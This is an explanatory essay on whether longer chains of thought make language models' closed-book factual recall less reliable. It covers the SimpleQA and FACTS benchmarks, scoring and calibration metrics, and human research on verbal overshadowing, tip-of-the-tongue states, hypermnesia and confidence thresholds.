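# Does Longer Reasoning Make Factual Recall Less Reliable in Language Models?

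## What reliable recall means and how it is measured

A language model asked "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" can name someone immediately or write several hundred words of reasoning first. The correct answer, Michio Sugeno, can't be worked out from the question, so the model has to recall it from what it learned in training. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning first helps the model recall the name.

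Google's developer guide for its Gemini models lists fact retrieval among the easy tasks that do not require thinking, and gives "Where was DeepMind founded?" as an example. Results on harder facts are mixed. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that models with reasoning switched on reached correct answers that they almost never produced with it off. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models and found that additional reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy and often led to more wrong answers. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) documents cases in which Qwen3 models answer correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it. These findings can all be true because they use different comparisons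 and measures.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer. The reasoning budget is how much reasoning a developer or user allows or requires. They can set it by choosing an effort level, limiting the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), or forcing the model to continue reasoning. Chains of thought help with mathematics and code, where each step uses the result of the one before. A single-hop question can be answered with one fact and has no such steps, so it would be surprising if reasoning helped there.

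Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its trained weights, without search or documents. A closed-book question is one the model must answer from that knowledge alone. A model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right in at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually gets it right on all four questions about it, two in each direction, without the passage. Reasoning might bring out a fact that is encoded but not known. If training never stored the fact, the model can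 only infer it from other facts or guess.

### How closed-book tests grade an answer

The question about the award comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. They could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was incorrect. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers matched. After checking 1,000 questions further, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty.

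A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "I don't know" is not attempted. Naming Weghorst but adding that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, however unsure the wording. The grades seem dependable, since Wei and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand and disagreed with two. The scheme is still in use, for instance in *Cortex* (2026), where a reply too vague to make a factual claim also counts as not attempted.

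Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They found near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), wrong reference answers and sources that contradicted each other. They also gave numerical answers an explicit acceptable range and changed how the grader treats hedging. Under OpenAI's original instructions, a response that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters without settling on one is incorrect, but under the revised instructions it counts as "not attempted". A model that habitually lists candidates will therefore show fewer errors on the newer test even if its recall is no better. This matters here because reasoning models think through candidate answers. Scores on SimpleQA Verified are close to perfect when models can use search tools, so the test measures recall only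 without them.

FACTS Parametric, part of the suite described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has 2,104 questions that reflect what people look up. Many read like search queries ("triphosgene boiling point"). Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which model developers very probably train on. The grader has a fourth option, "unknown", for when it cannot determine whether the response agrees with the reference.

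All three tests use questions chosen to be difficult. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong, and Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had missed. An error rate of 40% on such a test is useful mainly for comparing one model or setting with another, not for estimating how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

### From grades to scores

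Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted, also called abstentions. Most of the scores in this literature are combinations of the three:

- Accuracy is c/(c+i+n), the share of all questions answered correctly. Abstentions count as not correct.
- The hallucination ratio is i/(c+i+n), the share of all questions answered wrongly. Abstentions do not count as wrong.
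- The answer rate is (c+i)/(c+i+n), the share of questions that receive an answer, right or wrong.
- Precision is c/(c+i), the share of attempted answers that are right. SimpleQA calls it "correct given attempted" and FACTS calls it "attempted accuracy".
- The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which simplifies to 2c/(2c+2i+n).

Metrics with similar names can have different denominators. The "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. It describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and it can be far higher than the hallucination ratio for the same responses.

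The scores can diverge. Suppose, for example, that a model answers the same 100 questions twice, once with short reasoning and once with long reasoning.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 41 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 30 |
| Not attempted | 45 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 41% |
| Hallucination ratio | 15% | 30% |
| Answer rate | 55% | 71% |
| Precision | 73% | 58% |
| F-score | 52% | 48% |

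Long reasoning raises accuracy by one point, but it doubles the hallucination ratio and makes the model worse on every measure that takes wrong answers into account. The hallucination rate, as defined in *AA-Omniscience*, rises from 25% (15 of 60) to 51% (30 of 59).

Whether short or long reasoning is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. Short reasoning then scores 40 − 15p and long reasoning 41 − 30p, so long reasoning scores higher only if p is below 1/15. Someone using the model for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers should therefore let it reason longer. At p = 1, the penalty that Jackson and colleagues use, short reasoning scores 25 and long reasoning 11. At p = 9, which might suit a question about a drug dose, both scores are negative,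 and a model that always abstained would score higher.

The F-score is a compromise, and it can reward guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess with an even chance of being right always raises the expected F-score, but the actual threshold is lower. If a model would get one more question right with probability q, answering it gives an expected F-score of (2c+2q)/(2c+2i+n+2), while abstaining gives 2c/(2c+2i+n+1). Answering gives the higher expected score whenever q exceeds c/(2c+2i+n+1), or roughly half the current F-score. For the short-reasoning run, that threshold is about 26%. Long reasoning brought 16 more attempts but a net gain of only one correct answer, or about 6%, so the F-score fell.

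Real models show the same split. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%, but o3 abstained on only 1.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%. GPT-5 scored higher on precision (64.3% to 58.2%) and on F-score (59.7% to 57.6%). In a more extreme case from the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have nearly the same F-score, 8.6% and 8.2%, but GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrongly and Claude 3 Haiku 19.6%, a difference that matters when choosing a model for factual work.

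*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual way of scoring models to a school exam that gives a point for a right answer and none for a blank. A student who wants marks should always guess, and developers who tune models for accuracy teach them to do the same. This matters for reasoning because longer reasoning tends to make models answer more often. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions together.

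The wording of the prompt also affects these numbers. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions under this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two models. Comparing answer rates across models given different prompts is therefore risky.

The three counts together don't show which questions changed. The totals in the table could arise because the model attempted 16 questions that it had previously declined and got one right. It would then have guessed more, but no fact would have become harder to recall. The same totals could also arise because 15 correct answers turned wrong and 16 abstentions turned correct, in which case reasoning would have made many facts harder to recall and many others easier. Only a question-by-question comparison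 can distinguish these cases. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* makes this comparison and separately counts the questions where thinking overturns a correct direct answer.

Gekhman and colleagues use another measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It suits their question of whether a model can recall a fact at all, but it is a poor guide to reliability. A model that names Sugeno once in every hundred independent attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%, yet a user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong name or none.

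### Confidence

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence helps users identify which answers to doubt. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is correct on three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can also ask it the same question many times, as Wei and colleagues did, and use the frequency of the most common answer as its confidence.

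Three statistics are common, and Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) use all of them in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher is better for AUROC.

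Expected calibration error and AUROC can disagree. If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. The Brier score, here 0.21, reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show which of the two causes a poor score.

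If a wrong answer carries a penalty of p, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right exceeds p/(1+p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. A model with reliable confidence estimates could apply whichever threshold its user needs.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Does reasoning hurt recall?" can mean three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

**Comparing reasoning off with reasoning on** tests whether some reasoning is better than none. The cleanest comparison uses a hybrid model, which has a setting for either answering directly or reasoning first. Both modes use the same weights, so the model's parametric knowledge stays constant. Its habits may still differ between modes, because training may have prepared it better for one than for the other. Turning reasoning off also doesn't always eliminate it. Google warns that the "minimal" setting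 on its Gemini models does not guarantee that reasoning is off, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models told not to think still write out visible inferences before answering, more often on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones.

A comparison of **less reasoning with more** changes only the reasoning budget. The model reasons in both conditions, with the same weights and mode. The experimenter usually sets only a request or a ceiling, so the length of the trace has to be measured. A low ceiling can also cut the reasoning off midway. Zhao and colleagues saw this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which abstained on a question after its trace was truncated but answered it wrongly when given a larger budget. Even for a single model, the result may differ from that of comparing reasoning off with reasoning on. In their tests, GPT-5 mini made fewer errors on SimpleQA when reasoning increased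 from almost none to a little, but more when it increased from a little to a lot.

**Comparing models trained to reason with models that were not** is a way to test whether the training itself changes what a model recalls or how readily it guesses. Yoon and colleagues, for example, compared three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B with the ordinary instruction-tuned version. These models share the same pretrained base, but later training changes their weights, and the two kinds of model usually write different amounts before answering, so a gap between them could come from the training or from the extra text. Comparing released models from different companies or generations controls for even less, since size and training data may also differ.

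## Human experiments on describing faces and explaining preferences

Long before language models had optional reasoning modes, psychologists studied how putting things into words affects people's performance. In the usual experiment, volunteers see or taste something, half of them put it into words, and everyone then takes a test of memory or judgment. In several well-known experiments, the people who used words did worse. Whether this applies to factual recall, such as naming an award winner, depends on why they did worse and how much of the finding has replicated.

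### The robbery video

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery. Half later wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. In the first study, 64% of those who had listed states and capitals chose the right man, against 39% of those who had described him. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing. Both groups spent the time writing, so the gap came from what they wrote about, not the effort of writing.

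The finding entered the textbooks, but later studies gave mixed results. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reports that a 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham found an average effect of 0.12 on a scale close to an ordinary correlation. With two equal groups and a success rate near one half, this means their success rates differed by about 12 percentage points, half the original gap. Even this estimate may have been too high, because the published studies contained more significant results than their small samples should have produced, which suggests that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

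Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, organised a much larger test with Schooler's help. Thirty-one laboratories used the original video and photographs and registered their plans in advance. Participants wrote for five minutes, spent 20 minutes on a crossword and then saw the line-up, where they could also answer "not present". The organisers had meant to copy the first 1990 study, but their protocol put the description before the crossword instead of after it. One laboratory noticed the mistake, and the organisers arranged a second round in the intended order, a decision they made before anyone had analysed the first round's data.

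The table gives the results of both rounds. The identification rates are the averages that Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018) cite in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*.

| | Description right after the video | Description 20 minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| What followed the description | 20-minute crossword, then line-up | Line-up at once |
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
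| Correct, control group | 55% | 54% |
| Correct, after describing | 51% | 38% |
| Pooled difference, in points (95% interval) | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

All 22 laboratories found a loss with the later description, and the average was not far from the original 25 points. With the immediate description, no single laboratory could rule out an effect of zero, and the loss became visible only when Alogna and colleagues combined their results. The 1990 paper had reported a 22-point loss for a similar order, but its sample was so small that the true loss could have been anywhere from 1 to 44 points.

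So timing matters a great deal, though this comparison can't show why. Moving the description later lengthens the wait between seeing the robber and describing him, and removes the wait between describing him and seeing the line-up. If the longer wait before the description causes the effect, it could affect most witnesses. But if the cause is going straight from the description to the line-up, the effect should be rare in police work, since witnesses seldom do that.

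Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear effect amplification*, tested intermediate delays in two online studies of 4,501 and 3,174 American adults. Describing the robber 5 or 10 minutes after the video made almost no difference to line-up accuracy, but describing him at 14, 15 and 20 minutes lowered it by 8, 7 and 6 points. People who described him at 14 minutes went directly to the line-up, while those who did so at 15 minutes first spent another five minutes on puzzles, yet the losses were nearly the same. This suggests that the delay before the description matters more than the delay after it.

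The data seem too noisy to support the researchers' further claim that the effect begins abruptly between 12 and 14 minutes. The losses at 11 and 12.5 minutes were 3 and 5 points, which could equally reflect a gradual rise. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the effects at 10 and 15 minutes differ by 6.5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4. The effect is also fragile, since in pilot tests it appeared among people using desktop computers but not among those on phones or tablets.

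A side result of the same work concerns how the amount of verbal thinking affects accuracy. At the 20-minute delay, Protzko and colleagues had some people write for one minute instead of five. Accuracy fell from 31% to 23% with the short task and from 30% to 24% with the long one. Even one minute of describing the robber seems to have lowered accuracy, and four more minutes had no detectable further effect.

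### Worse memory or more caution

A witness who fails to pick the robber may remember him less well, or may just have become less willing to pick anyone. The 1990 experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations because the robber was in every line-up, so refusing to choose was always an error. Judging a language model by accuracy alone has the same problem when the model can abstain.

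Clare and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Verbalizing facial memory*, therefore added line-ups without the perpetrator. After describing him, people were more reluctant to identify anyone from either kind of line-up, which made them less accurate when he was there and more accurate when he wasn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "not present" option. Their explanation is that struggling to describe a face makes people realise how hard the task is. This can't fully explain overshadowing, since Chin and Schooler cite two other studies that found it even when participants had to choose someone.

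Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the two things separately. It assumes that every face feels familiar to some degree, the guilty person's more so on average, and that a witness makes an identification when the feeling passes a threshold. Let H be the share of witnesses who identify the guilty person when shown him, F the share who identify an innocent person when shown one, and z the function that converts a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. Then

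- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well witnesses tell guilty from innocent, and
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 measures how cautious they are.

Brent Wilson and colleagues reran both versions of the robbery experiment with these quantities in mind. In two of their experiments, each with about 1,200 students, participants saw a single photograph of either the robber or an innocent man. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the published rates in the first two.

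| | Immediate: control | Immediate: described | Delayed: control | Delayed: described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the robber (H) | 65% | 57% | 68% | 43% |
| Identified an innocent man (F) | 29% | 18% | 25% | 17% |
| d′ | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Describing the robber made people more cautious whether they did it immediately or after a delay, but it made them worse at telling him from an innocent man only when they did it after the delay. The researchers' fuller analysis, which uses confidence ratings to trace H and F across many thresholds, supports the second finding. The area under the resulting curve fell from 0.77 to 0.70 with the delayed description and did not change significantly with the immediate one. Their two experiments with six-person line-ups showed the same pattern for telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

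Wilson and colleagues also asked how far a court could trust a witness's identification. They divided the number of guilty suspects identified by the number of all suspects identified, guilty or innocent, which is close to precision in a language model. In the delayed line-up experiment, highly confident identifications were right 91% of the time after a description and 95% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. With single photographs, the figure was 87% in both groups. People who had described the robber recognised him less often, but when they were sure, they were about as reliable as people who hadn't described him.

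*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) repeated the delayed version of the experiment with a new video, using 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 and 1,000 aged 60 or over. Laura Mickes worked on both this study and the one by Wilson's group, and reviewers had accepted the analysis plan before data collection. Describing the perpetrator made participants in both age groups more cautious, which reduced correct identifications, but it did not reduce their ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. This result does not fit the simple conclusion that delayed descriptions damage memory while immediate ones only induce caution.

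The counts that Protzko and colleagues published don't settle whether describing a face weakens memory or only makes people more cautious, either. In their main 20-minute condition, describers were correct less often (24% against 30%) but also picked a wrong face less often (37% against 47%), so 39% of the people who picked anyone were right in both groups. At 15 minutes, that proportion fell from 39% to 32%. Every line-up included the robber, so these figures are only a rough guide. The greater caution looks solid, as far as these experiments can establish it. Memory loss after a delayed description is plausible, but the evidence is mixed.

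### How a description could damage a memory

Psychologists have two main explanations for the memory loss, if it is real. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally proposed that people later confuse the face with their own description of it, including its errors.

The most direct support comes from an experiment by Christian Meissner and colleagues, in which 240 students saw a photograph of a man for ten seconds. Students who then had to fill 25 numbered lines with a description of him, even if they felt they were guessing, picked the right face 27% of the time. The rate was 63% for students warned to report only what they were sure of, 52% for those given ordinary instructions, and 42% for those who described nothing. Careful description therefore led to better recognition than no description.

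The pressured students wrote an average of 0.84 wrong details, the ordinary group 0.48 and the careful group 0.09, though the difference between the first two could be chance. Across all the descriptions, students who later picked the wrong face had written an average of 0.85 wrong details, and those who picked the right one 0.15. Chin and Schooler object that the difficulty of filling 25 lines may shake people's confidence and so make them choose more cautiously. That seems unlikely here, because the groups did not differ significantly in how often they declined to choose, and the pressured students mostly picked the wrong face.

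Studies of expertise give some further support. Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, describe it or not, and then pick it out from among others. Describing the wine hurt recognition only for regular wine drinkers without formal training, who could presumably taste more than they could say. It didn't hurt trained experts, who had the words for what they tasted, or people who didn't drink wine. Melcher and Schooler later assigned people to learn about mushrooms either by eye or through concepts. Describing a mushroom mostly hurt the first group and helped the second.

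But the content of descriptions doesn't easily explain several other results that Chin and Schooler review. Many studies found no link between the quality of a description and later recognition. In one experiment, describing a man's face also impaired memory for a woman's face that people had not described, and vice versa. In another, describing a car impaired memory for a face, though wrong details about a car could hardly replace a memory of a face. After seeing 13 faces and describing only the last, people were worse at recognising the other 12.

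This is why Schooler and others proposed that verbalising changes how people look at things afterwards. We recognise a face largely as a whole, but we describe it feature by feature, and the habit may carry over into the line-up. Macrae and Lewis got a similar effect without any description. They showed people large letters made up of small ones. Compared with a control group, people who had to read out the small letters were later worse at identifying the robber, and people who read out the large letters were better. Listening to music or working on a maze between description and line-up can remove the overshadowing, as one would expect if the cause were a temporary habit of attention. But Chin and Schooler admit that few researchers had measured the supposed shift directly. They expected different mechanisms to matter in different situations, which still seems sensible.

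Neither explanation alone predicts that the delay before describing matters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a description written after 20 minutes is vaguer and fits everyone in the line-up. They gave descriptions from their experiments to 128 new students who hadn't seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. The success rate was 14% with immediate descriptions and 3% with delayed ones. The difference supports their idea, but guessing would have given 12.5%, so even the immediate descriptions carried almost no usable information about whose face it was.

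Describing a face can also help people recognise it later, so words do not always harm visual memory. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people see a series of faces, describe some of them as soon as each one disappears, and later recognise those faces better than faces followed by counting backwards. Describing seems to help most when it comes soon after viewing and well before the test. The effect also depends on the type of material and test. *Dissociating Positive and Negative Influences of Verbal Processing* (2012) found that describing interfered with recognition of unfamiliar faces and objects but not familiar ones, and the experiments in *When do words hurt?* showed that the demands of the final memory test can reverse the effect.

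### Explaining a preference

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler applied a similar idea to taste in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). Students tasted five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The average correlation with ratings by trained tasters from the magazine *Consumer Reports* was 0.55 for students who had just tasted the jams and 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons.

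In a second study, students chose among psychology courses using information that included ratings from people who had taken them. Those who analysed their reasons were less likely than a control group to favour the highly rated courses. The paper's explanation is that people don't have good access to why they like something. When asked, they come up with reasons that are plausible and easy to state, then adjust their opinion to match.

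However, agreement with experts is a questionable standard, because a student who prefers a jam the magazine disliked has made no mistake. The drop from 0.55 to 0.11 shows that analysing reasons moved people away from the shared opinion, but calling this worse judgment requires a further assumption.

A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used a better standard, the person's own later opinion. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture. Those who had thought about their reasons were more likely to take a humorous one. Three weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students were. The researchers suggest that analysing reasons had changed the students' attitudes only temporarily, and that their original preferences returned after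 they had chosen a poster.

Chin and Schooler list related effects on reasoning. Thinking aloud impaired performance on insight problems, where the solution tends to arrive all at once, but not on step-by-step analytic problems. When people had to explain their ratings of how well two stories matched, they rated all the matches higher and were worse at telling a real analogy from a superficial resemblance.

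### Distraction against deliberation

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006) went further in *On Making the Right Choice*, reporting that people make complicated decisions better after being distracted than after thinking. Participants read about four imaginary cars, one of which had the largest share of good features. They then either thought about the choice for four minutes or solved anagrams for the same time. Thinking helped when each car had four listed features, but the distracted group chose the best car more often when each had twelve. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that an unconscious process weighs many features better than conscious thought can.

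Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran a replication with 399 participants under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage from distraction. Their accompanying meta-analysis found that earlier positive reports came from small studies with too little statistical power. They concluded that there was no reliable evidence for the advantage.

The failure doesn't undermine the jam and poster studies, which did not involve unconscious deliberation. Their participants explained a reaction to something they had just tasted or seen. The car studies asked people to combine written facts that were no longer in view, so there was nothing for a description to distort. Still, the failure is a reason for care with the older preference studies, which also used modest samples and came from the same period of psychology. The poster result is more persuasive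 than the jam result because people judged their own choices. None of these studies has had a test comparable to the 31-laboratory replication of the robbery experiment.

### From faces and jams to names and dates

The most natural reason to expect overshadowing is that a face is hard to put into words, as the students who tried to find the robber from a written description discovered. That reason doesn't apply to a question such as who received an award in 2010, because someone who remembers the name "Michio Sugeno" can write it down without losing any information. The idea that people stop seeing the face as a whole doesn't apply either, since a name or date has no comparable visual whole.

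The tests also differ: a witness at a line-up only has to recognise the right face among those shown, whereas a model answering a closed-book question has to produce candidate answers itself, which thinking in words might help it do. Experiments in which people recall facts with more time and effort are therefore a closer comparison for language models than the robbery-video experiments.

The change in caution may not carry over to language models. People became more reluctant to choose after describing a face, whereas models tend to answer more often when they reason for longer. If longer reasoning makes a model less reliable because it guesses more, the robbery experiments are a poor precedent.

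Meissner's experiment is more relevant because the harm there seems to have come from writing down false details, which could happen with any subject. Someone made to keep writing about a half-remembered award might put down several wrong names and later mistake one of them for a memory. The 25 numbered lines resemble a reasoning budget that a model has to use up. The effect could be worse for a model, because its earlier guesses remain in its input when it answers, whereas the students could no longer see their descriptions. The experiment also suggests a remedy, since the students who wrote only what they were sure of did better than those who wrote nothing.

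The preference studies are less similar to factual recall than the face studies are. Analysing reasons can change which jam a person likes, and therefore the answer to a question of taste, but it can't change who won an award. The preference for reasons that are easy to state might still carry over. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, so a person reasoning about the award named after him might well settle on a neural network pioneer and miss Sugeno, who is known for work on fuzzy systems.

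## Human experiments on recalling facts with more time and effort

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is sure they know a name but can't produce it. This is the nearest human equivalent of a language model failing to recall a fact it has encoded. If extra effort ever helps recall, it should help here, because the answer is in memory and only the search has failed.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

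Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read the definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students and asked them for the words. The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. Those trying to recall "sampan", a small Chinese boat, thought of similar-sounding words such as Saipan, Siam and sarong, and words with similar meanings such as barge, houseboat and junk. When Brown and McNeill could establish which word a student was trying to recall, the student had guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. The words that students listed as similar in meaning began with that letter only 8% of the time, so thinking about the topic alone doesn't explain the correct guesses.

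People who fail to recall an answer can therefore still recall part of it, and they often recall the rest if they keep trying. Alan Brown (1991) concluded in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* that people find the missing word during the episode about half the time.

Cues help if they supply what is missing. *Tip-of-the-tongue states reoccur because of implicit learning, but resolving them helps* (D'Angelo and Humphreys, 2015) found that spelling cues helped people find the word, and that finding it made them less likely to get stuck on it again. *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* (Oliver and Humphreys, 2019) reports that cues about meaning have not had this lasting benefit. This fits the task, because the definition had already given people the meaning and they lacked only the sound. Someone trying to remember an award winner may instead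 lack the link between the award and the person, and a related fact such as the winner's field could then be the better cue.

Spending longer trying to recall a word can make people more likely to get stuck on it again later. In *Learning to Fail* (2008), when people reported a tip-of-the-tongue state, Warriner and Humphreys had them keep trying for either 10 or 30 seconds, chosen at random, before giving them the answer. Two days later, people were almost twice as likely to get stuck again on the words with the longer delay. Because the delays were random, word difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. Warriner and Humphreys think that people had been practising the failure. D'Angelo and Humphreys later found that the length of the delay mattered only if people spent it actively trying to retrieve the word.

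To see what people might be learning, Oliver and Humphreys had 40 students think aloud for 15 seconds whenever they were stuck on a word, showed them the answer, and tested them again a week later. Students got stuck again on 41% of the words they had failed to find the first time and on 15% of those they had found unaided, though they may simply have known the second group better. In 22 of the 84 cases where students got stuck again, they came up with some of the same information as before, often a fragment of the word. In an interview with the British Psychological Society, Humphreys advised people to look the word up or, failing that, to "stop trying, you are just digging yourself in deeper".

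In these experiments, a longer search makes the next attempt worse because it changes the person's memory. They don't show that it makes the current answer worse. A language model's weights don't change while it answers, so a failed search in one conversation can't impair its recall in the next in this way.

### More attempts, more items

Erdelyi and Becker (1974) had people try several times to recall the same pictures without seeing them again, and people recalled more pictures on later attempts. Psychologists call this hypermnesia. *Effects of Visual Imagery Ability on Hypermnesia for Pictures and Words* recounts that the original work found it for pictures but not for words. Later researchers have found it for both. Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026), in *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*, put the usual gain at only two to five percentage points.

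That figure is the net effect of people recovering some items and forgetting others. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' experiments, 44 students learned a list of 15 words and half an hour later took three recall tests, with the first letter of each word as a cue and six seconds to answer. On the second test, they recalled an average of 2.1 words they had missed on the first and missed 0.6 they had recalled. The net gain of about 10 percentage points was unusually large, and the third test added another 5.

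The time limit was probably part of the reason. Someone who thought of a word after seven seconds was too late to give it on that test but could give it on the next one. When Hirsch and colleagues showed all the letters at once and let people answer in any order, the cues no longer produced the larger gains.

An older comparison also suggests that time matters more than the number of attempts. Roediger and Thorpe (1978), in *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia*, gave some people three short tests and others a single test of the same total length. Those who took three tests recalled no more distinct items than those who took one. Payne and Roediger, in *Hypermnesia occurs in recall but not in recognition*, found reliable gains when people had to recall words but not when they only had to recognise them. Extra time seems to help people come up with candidate answers, which a recognition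 test already supplies.

Spending longer on recall can also increase errors. In *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004), people saw some pictures, imagined others, and then tried repeatedly to recall them. They recalled more items over time, but they also more often said they had seen something they had only imagined. A single prolonged attempt had similar results. The errors appeared whether or not people had to produce a set number of answers, so a greater willingness to guess can't fully explain them. They were especially common when people had made their earlier attempts without considering where each memory came from. Longer remembering seems to have made memory reports less accurate here, much as forced detail may have in Meissner's experiment.

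### Deciding whether to answer

The reliability of people's answers depends on what they choose to report as well as how much they recall. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, model this choice in three steps. A person retrieves the best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives it only if their estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

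Suppose someone has a best guess for each of 100 questions and judges perfectly how likely each guess is to be right. They are 90% sure of 30 answers, 60% sure of 20, 30% sure of another 20 and 10% sure of the last 30. The table shows what happens as they lower their threshold.

| Threshold | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 | 3 | 70 | 90% |
| 50% | 39 | 11 | 50 | 78% |
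| 20% | 45 | 25 | 30 | 64% |
| None | 48 | 52 | 0 | 48% |

The person knows as much in the last row as in the first. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% adds 12 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, while going from 20% to no threshold adds 3 correct and 27 wrong. Someone who looked only at accuracy, which rises from 27% to 48%, might think the person's memory had improved.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. One group produced the answers themselves, and another chose from five options. Everyone first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and rated their confidence. They then took the test again with the option to skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost either one shekel or ten.

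Students who had to produce their own answers got 47% right and 53% wrong when they couldn't skip. When they could skip, and a wrong answer cost one shekel, they got 38% right and, by a rough calculation, 11% wrong. Only about 1% of answers differed between the two rounds, so the students had hardly changed what they retrieved. A simple confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. Across both groups, the average threshold was 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one. The ideal thresholds were 50% and 91%, from the formula p/(1+p), where p is the penalty in shekels. The students therefore raised their thresholds when the penalty was larger, but by less than the formula recommends.

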